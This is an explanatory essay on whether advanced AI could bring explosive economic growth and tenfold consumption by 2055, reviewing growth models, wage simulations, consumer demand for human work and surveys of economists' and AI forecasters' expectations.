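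With its default settings, GATE clearly predicts growth that is too fast. Potlogea and Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's commentary on the model, call its prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's programme of data centres. They are not sure why investment plans fall so far below the model's figure. Investors may doubt that they would keep the profits, or the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

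Potlogea and Ho tried to slow growth in the GATE model by adding three assumptions: AI developers capture only part of the value they create, investors are unsure how much AI will ever be able to automate, and displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. With all three, growth is 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive near full automation. But GATE counts a task as automated once AI could do it, even if nobody uses AI for it. The model also leaves out robots and the time firms take to adopt the technology. Other omissions could make growth faster, namely ordinary technological progress and the possibility that AI improves its own software very quickly. They conclude that nobody should be 99% sure either way about explosive growth this century.

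The model gives good reason to think that bottleneck tasks alone would not keep growth slow if automation happened quickly, but it is weak evidence about when that could happen.

### Why were the early forecasts so low?

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) cites published estimates of what AI will add to growth over the next decade, ranging from 0.1 to 30 percentage points a year. The best-known low estimate comes from a 2024 paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year and got an estimate ten times as high. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs each used.

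| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Acemoglu started from tasks worth 20% of GDP and assumed AI would be profitable for 23% of them, or 4.6% of GDP. He assumed it would cut the labour cost of those tasks by 27%. Labour accounts for 53.5% of their value, so the gain is 0.66% of GDP over ten years, or 0.07% a year. Aghion and Bunel's inputs are each at most three times as large as Acemoglu's, but multiplying them together gives a result ten times as large.

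At least two of Acemoglu's inputs are out of date because AI has improved. His 27% cost saving came from early experiments in which people used an AI assistant to write texts or answer customers. AI agents now complete whole jobs by themselves, which can save most of the labour cost. The tasks that AI can affect now also make up well over 20% of GDP. His 23% figure for profitable automation may be less outdated, since it depends on what firms do.

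Newer numbers would not fully fix the calculation, because the formula works only for small changes. Even if AI affected every task, were profitable everywhere and eliminated all labour costs, the formula would give a rise in total factor productivity of only 57% with Aghion and Bunel's labour share, or less than 5% a year over ten years. It leaves out machines that build more machines or do research. The formula was a reasonable way to estimate the effect of the chatbots of 2023, but it is of little use for forecasting full automation.

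### Which conditions would fast growth need?

Moll and Imas do not doubt that AI is becoming very capable. They think an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but that double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years would need five other things as well:

- Machines take over work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
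- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

Fast growth looks less likely when it depends on five conditions than when it depends on only one. If each condition had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be 17%. But they probably aren't independent, because AI good enough to automate research would also be better at helping firms adopt it and at fixing security flaws. The five conditions also aren't equally necessary for tenfold consumption by 2055.

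Moll and Imas also leave open what happens after about 2041. If growth averages 4.5% a year until then, in the middle of their suggested range, income will almost double. To reach ten times today's level in the following 15 years, it would have to grow by an average of nearly 12% a year. Their view therefore allows for tenfold consumption by the mid-2050s, but only if growth speeds up greatly soon after 2041.

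#### Adoption

Electricity is the usual example of slow adoption. In reply to a prediction that AI would raise American growth above 20% within ten years, *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022) points out that electricity, consumer goods and fast transport made the world entirely different in the fifty years after 1870, yet the growth statistics for that period show nothing extreme. This is less surprising given that growth of 2% a year makes people 2.7 times as rich in fifty years.

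Part of the delay came from factory owners, many of whom first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and changed nothing else. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own small motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. Organizations may need to make similar changes to benefit fully from AI. A hospital that uses AI to write up notes saves some of the doctors' time, but to let AI do most of the diagnosis, it would have to change its staffing, its records and its legal responsibility for mistakes.

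*MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* also compares AI with electrification and expects its effects to take "quite a while". In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast the light bulb with the dynamo, which generates electric current. The light bulb raised output per hour as it spread, but growth returned to normal once everybody had it. The dynamo had a longer effect because it made further inventions possible. If AI only made existing office work cheaper, it would raise growth temporarily, as the light bulb did, however quickly people adopted it.

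The best reply is that AI can spread much faster than electric power did. Desk work already happens on internet-connected computers, so offices don't need new wiring first. AI can also do some of the reorganising, such as rewriting old software, and new firms that start out with AI can take customers from slow ones. This argument is weaker for physical work, where someone has to build and deliver the robots. Electricity took about seventy years to come into ordinary use. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, AI would take until 2092 at that pace, or until 2057 at twice that pace. To meet the forecast date, AI therefore has to spread more than twice as fast as electricity did. That seems plausible for desk work and much less certain for building sites and hospitals.

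Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think the pace will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. They too expect those abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they see a widening gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Conversable Economist likewise treats slow organisational and political change as a separate bottleneck, which would spread the gains over a few decades. If that meant twenty to forty years from 2030, the gains would arrive between 2050 and 2070, so this estimate leaves open whether they would come by 2055.

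#### Spending and scarce inputs

Even if AI is adopted quickly, growth could stay modest if people spend a shrinking share of their money on what machines make. Suppose machines produce 70% of what people buy and their output grows by 30% a year, while the rest grows by 2%. The economy then grows by about 22%. As machine-made goods get cheaper, people spend more of their income on the rest. Once the machines' share of spending falls to 20%, the economy grows by less than 8%, even though machine output still grows by 30% a year. Economists call this bottleneck the Baumol effect.

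Moll and Imas suggest that messy jobs, services in which the human relationship matters, and scarce physical inputs could keep a large share of spending. But the share spent on machine-made goods falls because people already have so many of them, so people may be several times richer by the time growth slows. The Baumol effect is therefore a stronger argument against decades of explosive growth than against a single tenfold rise.

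Land is a harder case, because nobody can make much more of it. Land and other natural resources earn about 5% of income. If everything else became free and unlimited, and workers and machines found no better way to use the same land, output could rise at most twentyfold with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. At 0.3 it could rise only 3.6-fold, which would rule out a tenfold rise. These limits are too pessimistic over thirty years, since taller buildings put more homes on the same plot and better seeds grow more food in the same field. But the calculation shows that an input can limit growth even if it earns only a small share of income today. Beach houses and city-center homes will probably stay scarce, and people could still feel short of them even with ten times as much of nearly everything else.

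Chips and energy are different because firms can produce more of both, but a new chip factory or power plant takes years to build. A finished data centre also earns nothing until its power line is ready. Such delays can easily add five years to a forecast, but they can't explain a delay of fifty.

#### Buyers, investors and attackers

If machines replace workers, a shortage of buyers could hold back growth. Every dollar of output is a dollar of somebody's income, so the money to buy it exists. But if most of that income goes to rich owners, they may save a large part of it. Total spending holds up as long as firms borrow those savings to build more machines. If firms expect too few customers, they won't, and output falls short of what the economy could produce. Governments can respond by giving people money to spend, so the shortage would last only if they failed to do so.

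Investment is the half of this condition more likely to fail, because someone has to pay for each additional machine. In GATE, accounting for investors' uncertainty and developers' limited share of the gains lowers the ideal first-year spending on AI from 24% of world output to 15%. Actual spending is far below either figure. High profits from the first robots would probably persuade investors to spend more, but they need to see those profits first.

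Cyberattacks could slow growth considerably if they kept destroying capital. A single attack that cost 5% of output would set back an economy growing at 8% a year by about eight months. Attacks that destroyed an extra 2% of all capital every year would act like faster depreciation. They would cut growth from 8.3% to 6.3% a year in an economy where machines do all the work, capital is worth three years' output, and people save 40% of their income. After thirty years, people would be about six times as rich as at the start, instead of eleven times. But damage on that scale every year is hard to imagine without a war, and AI can also find and repair the flaws that attackers use.

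The condition about research is the least necessary, because cheap enough machines could produce double-digit growth with no improvement in technology. But if the machines are expensive at first, someone has to find ways to make them cheaper, and then the pace of research matters.

### Could governments and voters stop it?

Many rules require a human to do certain work. A doctor has to sign a prescription, and many countries require a qualified teacher in every classroom. Such rules can outlast the technical reasons for them, because the people whose jobs they protect have votes and trade associations. Full automation requires firms to use the machines, so laws alone could prevent it. Laws that covered only a small part of the economy would do less to prevent a tenfold increase in consumption.

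Voters can also oppose the data centres that AI runs on. In November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count, and they sided against data centres in nearly every one (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). For now this mostly affects where companies build, because a company refused by one town can build in another and firms can run AI from a distance. If whole states or countries refused, computing would become more expensive, and growth would slow to the extent that it depended on new chips.

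The strongest reason to expect such limits to give way is competition. If one country allowed machines to do most work and grew at 15% a year, it would be four times as rich after ten years, and neighbouring governments would have to justify their own limits to voters. Yet rich countries have kept tight limits on nuclear power and new housing for decades, at great economic cost. A forecast for today's rich countries in general also depends on most of them allowing automation, not just the boldest one.

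Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, bottleneck tasks and slow automation, and conclude that none decisively rules it out. An objection could still make explosive growth unlikely without ruling it out. FAI's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) describes their paper and Davidson's report as useful thought experiments but limited as a method. Regulation illustrates this limitation, because growth models have no good way to represent political decisions. A government can delay automation for a few years or for a generation, and its choice will probably depend on how automation affects voters' jobs and pay.

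## Would paid human work disappear, and what would happen to wages?

Machines that can do every job would not necessarily take every job, and the jobs that remained would not necessarily pay badly. People who expect AI to "end work" may mean any of four outcomes:

- Nobody has a paid job.
- Most people can find work, but it pays very little because a machine would do it for very little.
- People have well-paid jobs, but wages are a tiny part of all income.
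- People live on other income and work only because they like to, as some pensioners do now.

Paid human work is very unlikely to disappear entirely. As Albrecht points out in *You are not a horse*, demand for labour is zero only if no dollar that anyone spends reaches a human worker at any point in the supply chain, so one paid violin teacher would keep it above zero. But demand could still fall a long way, as it did for horses without reaching zero. Americans had about 27 million horses in 1920, and by 1960 their farms had only about 3 million horses and mules.

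The pay of the remaining jobs therefore matters more than whether any remain. Total wages can rise even as labour's share of output falls, because they equal that share times output. If the share drops from 60% to 5%, total wages still rise as long as output grows more than twelvefold. If output grows a hundredfold, they rise more than eightfold. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell compares this to the position of Italians, who earn a small share of the world's income but more than they would if they were the only people on Earth.

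### Why wages could rise and then collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can.) Adding up a column of numbers takes very little computation, while walking over rough ground takes a lot, even though people find it easy. As computers and AI improve, machines become able to do tasks that need more computation.

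This pushes wages up because machines make the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that still need people. It also pushes wages down because workers are left with fewer and fewer tasks, where they compete with one another. The table applies Korinek and Suh's formula to an economy with ten machines for every worker and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. Each machine does as much as one person in any task it can do. Output per worker and wages both start at 1.

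| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1 | 9% |

Wages more than quadruple by the time machines can do 70% of tasks, then fall back to where they started. At the end, each worker adds as much output as an eleventh machine would, and so earns what a machine earns.

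In reality people would also build more machines, which raises wages as long as some tasks still need a person. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. They simulate full automation within 20 years and within 5, the range that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. In the 20-year case, wages rise slightly and then collapse before machines can do everything. The paper's parameters imply a final wage 64% below the initial one. Cunningham reports an 85% fall for these simulations, but in the paper that figure comes from a separate example with a fixed amount of capital. In the 5-year case, wages collapse after about three years.

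Growth settles at 18% a year in the 20-year case, but this depends heavily on saving. Capital is worth two years' output, 10% of it wears out each year, and people end up saving 56% of their income. If they saved 25%, growth would be only 2.5%, so the simulation is a better guide to wages than to growth.

Wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because they assume a limit to how demanding tasks can be. Once machines can do the most demanding task a human can do, extra capital no longer makes workers scarce, however much people save. If there is no limit, the result depends on how fast machines take over more demanding tasks. With the paper's parameters, wages grow by 2% a year if the share of tasks that need people shrinks by 1% a year. They grow fastest, at 18% a year, if that share shrinks by 9% a year. If it shrinks by 12% a year, wages grow by 12% and output by 18%, so labour's share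 of output falls towards zero even though wages double every six years. If it shrinks by more than 18% a year, wages collapse even though some tasks will always need a person.

Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation followed by slow progress on the remaining tasks. Wages collapse at first, then start growing around the ninth year, once people have built enough machines to make workers scarce again. Even a temporary collapse could last long enough for many people to lose their homes.

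These simulations leave out technological progress beyond automation and scarce resources. If machines also do research, each machine produces more over time, and wages can rise even after full automation. Scarce resources push wages down. When a fixed resource such as land or minerals earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years and fall to the machine level after 25, even if the share of tasks that need people shrinks by only 1% a year. That is too pessimistic as a forecast because it assumes no improvement in technology beyond automation.

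The human brain can do only a finite amount of computation, so the list of tasks probably has an end. If so, the tasks machines never take over will be the ones people don't want them to do.

### What would a worker earn once machines can do everything?

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) starts from a similar assumption but reaches a more hopeful answer. In the model, wages settle at the value of the computing power that would replace the worker. Suppose a firm would need $30,000 worth of computing a year to do an accountant's work. Employing the accountant frees that computing for other uses, so the firm will pay her up to $30,000 a year.

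Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which doesn't. Machines eventually do every type of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. People may remain the only ones doing some supplementary work, provided it pays less than machines would cost. Since computing power keeps growing and the number of workers does not, labour's share of income falls to zero.

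Yet Restrepo argues that total wages never fall below their level before AGI, because any group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. The rest of the economy therefore has to offer them at least as much.

This result differs from the 64% fall in Korinek and Suh because the two models make different assumptions about the economy before AGI. Restrepo's workers have no computing power and labour is the only input, whereas Korinek and Suh's workers already have plenty of capital, which makes their labour valuable. In both models, wages after full automation are at least as high as they would be if people had no machines at all, but that does little to protect today's wages. People in a real zone without AI would need land, tractors and electricity, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo accepts that scarce land or energy would break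 his argument, though he expects AI to expand the supply of both.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a $100,000 humanoid robot that works as many hours as five employees. If it lasts five years, it costs $9,000 a year for each employee it replaces, including running costs, or $15,000 if its owner also has to pay 30% interest. Wages for the same work could fall to roughly that level, because firms that could buy the robot would have little reason to pay a person $50,000. Cheaper goods would make up for part of the lost income, but rent might not fall.

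Restrepo also expects the path to these wages to depend on whether chips or algorithms are scarce. If firms know how to automate a job but lack the chips, they replace workers gradually, and total wages keep rising. If chips are plentiful and a better algorithm makes a job automatable, pay in that job can drop suddenly.

Some economists reply that people would always have a comparative advantage in something. Suppose that in an hour a robot can review 100 contracts or give four haircuts, while a person can review one contract or give two haircuts. The robot is better at both, but in the time it takes to give one haircut it could review 25 contracts, while a person could review only half a contract in the time they take to give one. So it makes sense for people to cut hair while the robots review contracts. This is true however good the robots are, as long as their number is limited and they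 are not better at everything by the same factor.

But if the robot rents for $2 an hour, its haircuts cost 50 cents each, and a barber who gives two an hour can earn at most $1. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital*, Paul Crowley asks why anyone would employ him if AI could do everything he does for less than the cost of his food. Comparative advantage doesn't answer his question, because both sides can gain from trade without the worker earning enough for food and rent. If insuring and supervising the barber costs more than $1 an hour, no one will hire him, even for no wage.

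Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, accept that wages could fall below what a person needs to survive, but still expect most people to become far richer because they could live on investments, property and government transfers. They compare humanity's position with that of the citizens of Qatar, where migrants make up 94% of the workforce and citizens receive a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month. Qatar shows that people can live very well on the work of others if they control the country's wealth and government, but it is little evidence of how people who control neither would fare. Barnett and colleagues also have a stake in the argument, since their company aims to bring about full automation as soon as possible.

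### Would people keep paying for human work?

Some customers may want a human even when a machine does the job equally well. *What will remain for people to do* adds that people may object on moral grounds to machines making certain decisions. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. But people might come to accept machine judges if they turned out to be much fairer than human ones.

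In *Transformative AI*, Korinek (2026) separates barriers to automation that will probably pass, such as distrust of machines or delays in building them, from more lasting reasons to employ people. Those reasons include human connection, sport, art, religion and the oversight of AI.

Ben Thompson is more optimistic, arguing in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that people will always want art, conversation and company from other people. He adds that 81% of Americans worked in farming in 1810 and 1% do now, and that the rest found work nobody had imagined, such as podcasting. This history is weak evidence, because former farm workers moved into jobs that machines couldn't do. Podcasting is also a poor model for mass employment, since one host can entertain a million listeners.

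Imas's *What will be scarce?* offers better evidence. It cites estimates that rising incomes explain over 75% of past shifts between sectors such as farming, manufacturing and services. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap is much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. In an experiment with art prints, people paid 44% more for a human-made print if it was the only copy, but 21% more for an only copy that AI had helped to make. Imas expects care, teaching, hospitality and crafts to take a growing share of spending in rich countries, though he accepts that labour's overall share may shrink.

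Still, rich families pay for teachers and waiters partly because no machine can yet replace them, so their spending doesn't show what they would do if a robot taught just as well. The experiment comes closer to testing whether people prefer human work, but they may care much more about who made a picture than about who changed a hospital bed.

Trammell first shows how even a mild preference for human work could keep the labour share high. Suppose machine-made goods could give a person at most ten units of satisfaction, and human performances at most one. Once people have nearly all ten, another robot adds almost nothing to their satisfaction, so they spend nearly all their extra money on performances, and the labour share can approach 100%.

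He doubts this will happen, for several reasons. Other things, such as natural beaches, will also stay scarce, and people may spend their money on those. A concert takes up an evening, so people may skip even a free one if machines offer something much better to do. Most importantly, machines can invent new goods instead of making more of the old ones. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today because competitors kept introducing new drinks. Forethought also cites Joachim Hubmer's finding that richer Americans spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. Labour's share of US income has fallen anyway, as firms found new uses for capital.

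Trammell concludes that people's preference for work done by humans will probably slow the fall in the labour share but won't reverse it. This seems right, but a small share could still support many jobs. The table assumes that output rises tenfold, the number of workers stays the same, and labour earns 60% of income today.

| Share of income paid for human work | Total wages compared with today |
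|---|---|
| 0.6% | one tenth |
| 6% | the same |
| 30% | 5 times |
| 60% | 10 times |

Wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation are now slightly less than 0.6% of GDP. In an economy ten times as large, everyone could keep a job at today's average pay if 6% of income went to human work of all kinds. That share seems achievable once childcare, nursing and teaching are included. But for wages alone to make the typical worker ten times as rich, human work would have to keep its current 60% share. Tenfold consumption therefore probably requires most people to have a large income from something other than work.

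The money would also have to reach many workers, not just a few stars. Korinek and Suh describe a case in which a shrinking group of highly skilled people earns more and more while everyone else earns only what a machine would cost for the same work. Personal services would spread the money more widely, but they use up customers' time. If every adult gave massages or private lessons for 30 hours a week, each adult's work would take up 30 hours of customers' time. Children, patients and old people could fill many of those hours, and some work, such as making furniture by hand, takes up none of the customer's time. Even so, a shortage of customers' time may limit mass employment more than a shortage of money does.

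### Who pays for the machines while wages fall?

Workers also provide some of the savings that pay for new machines. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) call the point at which automation could continue without those savings "breakaway". An economy reaches it when the savings of owners of machines and other capital cover both the upkeep of existing machines and the cost of automating more tasks.

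Suppose workers earn $60 and save 10% of it, while owners earn $40 and save 25%. Together they save $16, and suppose this is exactly what further automation costs. Owners could pay for it alone once they earned $64. But if firms replace workers with machines that are not yet very productive, wages might fall by $20 while owners gain only $4. Total savings then drop to $15, and automation slows for lack of money. If owners gained $10 instead, savings would rise to $16.50, even though the economy had shrunk.

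This is a theory of how automation could stall, and it has no dates or estimates for any real country. It also leaves out other sources of funding. Owners might save more if machines earned high returns, and firms could borrow from abroad. A shortage of workers' savings seems more likely to delay full automation than to prevent it.

In this model, if ordinary capital earns 30% of income, adding machine workers lowers wages only when the elasticity of substitution between machine and human workers is above about 3.3. Even if total wages fall to almost nothing, the remaining jobs can pay well, because a job still needs a person as long as machines can't do one of its essential tasks. If each job has ten essential tasks and machines can do a randomly chosen 90% of all tasks, 65% of jobs still need a person. If machines can do 99% of tasks, that share falls to 10%. These percentages probably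 overstate how many people would keep their jobs, since a firm can combine the remaining tasks from several jobs and give them to one person.

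## What do economists, forecasters and AI researchers expect?

Growth models can show what would happen if machines took over most tasks in ten years or in fifty, but not which is more likely. For that we have to rely on people's forecasts, which differ enormously. The typical economist expects the US economy to grow by about 2.5% a year in the late 2040s. Some AI forecasters think there is a roughly even chance that machines will outdo the best human experts at nearly everything before 2028.

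### Three versions of 2030

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the US economy in 2030 and 2050. Superforecasters are people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies, and the rest worked on AI policy. Everyone considered three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

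- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

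A task counts only if AI can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today, whether or not firms use AI for it. Economists on average gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 13% chance, the public gave it 18%, and half of the AI experts gave it between 5% and 20%.

These are the odds that a panel of experts would pick a scenario as the *best match* for the world in 2030. A world slightly closer to "rapid" than to "moderate" would count as rapid, so the chance that everything in the description comes true is lower. The Forecasting Research Institute reworded its result for the rapid scenario in *Introducing LEAP*, which covers a related panel, after readers pointed out this kind of problem. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* also criticizes the survey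 for offering only three scenarios. Anyone who expects less than the slow scenario, or far more than the rapid one, has to choose the nearest.

The table shows each group's median forecast for US growth, averaged over the five years before 2030 and the five years before 2050. "Overall" forecasts cover all scenarios, while "rapid" forecasts assume the rapid scenario happens. The last column shows the range in which respondents put 80% of the probability.

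| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid | 80% range for 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

For 2030, the economists' 80% range for annual growth is 1.0–4.0% overall and 1.2–5.5% in the rapid scenario. No group's median is close to 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth. But the economists' forecasts do differ from official ones, which put growth in the late 2040s at only 1.3–1.6%.

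In the table's rapid column for 2050, robots have been able to work in any home or factory for twenty years, yet economists expect the economy to grow by 3.5% a year. They also expect 55% of adults to be working or looking for work, down from 62.6% in 2025. Karger and colleagues attribute a little over half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI and the rest to demographic change and other trends. The economists' 80% range for this share runs from 45.5% to 61%, so even the low end is far from full automation.

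In written explanations summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the economists surveyed pointed to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. They also cited trade wars, ageing and the time needed to build power plants and data centres. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. The respondents with the highest forecasts expected AI to bring scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

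Economists also expect people to use generative AI in 62% of working hours in 2050 if the rapid scenario happens, while superforecasters expect 33%. Adoption that slow would explain much of the low growth they forecast. But it is hard to see why firms would use no AI in more than a third of working hours when it had been able to do most of the work for twenty years.

### Do the answers fit together?

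Median household income was $80,610 in 2023. In the rapid scenario, economists expect it to reach $100,000 by 2050 after inflation, a rise of 24%. Yet their growth forecasts imply an economy 2.3 times as large by then. They also expect labour's share of income to fall from 55% to 45%, but total pay would still be almost twice as high as now. Population growth would offset some of that increase, but not most of it.

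Economists may expect a small minority of workers to get nearly all the gains. It seems at least as likely that they extrapolated each series from its own past without checking that the forecasts were consistent with one another. The survey's web page displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues accept that this may have kept the forecasts too close to past trends. In the rapid scenario, AI experts expect faster growth than economists do but a lower household income, $95,000. Ten times today's household income would be about $806,000.

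The survey also gives some idea of how likely respondents consider very fast growth. Karger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each person's answers and pooled the curves. They capped growth at 10% so that a few extreme answers would not dominate the spread, although some AI experts had forecast growth well above that. The pooled curves give these chances of growth above 10% a year in the late 2040s:

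| Group | Overall | If the rapid scenario happens |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 5.6% |

These figures are probably too low, because the survey asked only for each person's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Someone who sees a 5% chance of explosive growth can give the same three numbers as someone who rules it out, since that 5% lies above the 90th percentile. Fitting a bell curve to those numbers then puts moderate growth in the top tenth.

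Tenfold consumption by 2055 would require fast growth for many years. If growth in the rapid scenario followed the economists' 90th percentile, rising from 5.5% in the late 2020s to 7% in the late 2040s and staying there, output would be 4.5 times today's level by 2050 and a little over six times by 2055. If it followed the AI experts' 90th percentile, which rises from 6.5% to 9.3%, output would reach ten times today's level by about 2055. So even assuming the rapid scenario, AI experts see only about a one-in-ten chance of enough growth, and the gains would still have to reach the typical household.

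### Is the disagreement about AI or about the economy?

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen estimates that economists published between 2023 and 2025. Twelve of them put the extra growth from AI at 2.8 percentage points a year or less. The International Monetary Fund's estimate for Europe is 0.2 points, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate for the US is 0.15. The two exceptions are Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation, at 18 points, and the GATE model, at 30. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, does not expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

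The twelve low estimates are not fully independent. The International Monetary Fund's estimate uses Acemoglu's formula with almost the same inputs, a European Central Bank estimate also uses the formula, and Penn Wharton uses his assumption that only 23% of the affected tasks are worth automating. If that assumption is wrong, several of the forecasts are wrong too.

In the two exceptions, machines can take over nearly all work, while most of the others estimate the effects of something like current AI. This fits Cunningham's own explanation, which Karger and colleagues quote: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, economists who expected the same AI would expect roughly the same growth.

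Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 2.4% normally and 3.4% in the rapid scenario, but one gives that scenario a 7% chance and the other 20%. About half of the economists give probabilities between those two. Their overall forecasts differ by only 0.13 percentage points. If they agree on the odds, but one expects 2% growth and the other 3% whatever happens to AI, their forecasts differ by 1 percentage point.

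Karger and colleagues split the variance of the economists' growth forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread, into four parts:

| Source of the spread | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 79% | 75% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16% | 19% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5% | 5% |
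| Disagreement between economists about the odds of the scenarios | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. Their disagreements with one another are almost entirely about how a given level of AI would affect the economy.

This is a fair description of the economists in the survey, but largely because they expect AI to matter so little. If both economists in the example expected 20% growth in the rapid scenario, the gap between their odds would separate their overall forecasts by 2.3 points instead of 0.13. The cap at 10% also reduces the influence of anyone who expects growth that high.

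The scenarios also describe AI only up to 2030. Two people who imagine the same AI in 2030 may have very different ideas of what it can do by 2045, and in their 2050 forecasts that difference looks like disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues note that people may also have pictured different things under the same label, but judge from the written explanations that the effect is small. They also dropped between 11% and 21% of the economists' answers on each question because they were inconsistent with one another.

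Economists and the heads of AI companies disagree considerably about how likely the rapid scenario is and how much it would raise growth. Amodei's figure of 10 to 15% a year is about three to four times what economists expect even if that scenario happens. If the economists' medians are treated as averages, becoming certain of the rapid scenario without changing their views on its effects would raise their growth forecast for 2050 from 2.5% to 3.5%. Keeping their 14% probability for the scenario but expecting it to bring 12.5% growth would raise the forecast to about 3.8%. Changing their minds about both would raise it to 12.5%, a much larger increase than the two separate changes added together. An economist could therefore largely agree with the heads of AI companies on one question and still forecast close to normal growth.

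### Who expects much faster change?

The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

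Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR thinks Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They then extended several trends, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and most of these implied that the superhuman researcher would arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

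A single estimate for a single company is a weak basis for this, especially as METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3. The group's forecasts have also moved a lot in one year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward the date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no change, and the jump followed in November. All three revisions were towards earlier dates, however. Forecasters who use evidence well should revise in either direction about equally often, so this run is a weak sign that the group was still being too cautious.

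None of this is a forecast of GDP. Firms still have to adopt software that outperforms top experts at desk work, and someone has to build the robots. But even if the forecast is five years too early, more than twenty years would remain before 2055 to do both.

Views on unemployment also differ widely. Karger and colleagues cite Amodei's suggestion in 2025 that AI could raise US unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The economists expect 6% in 2030 even in the rapid scenario.

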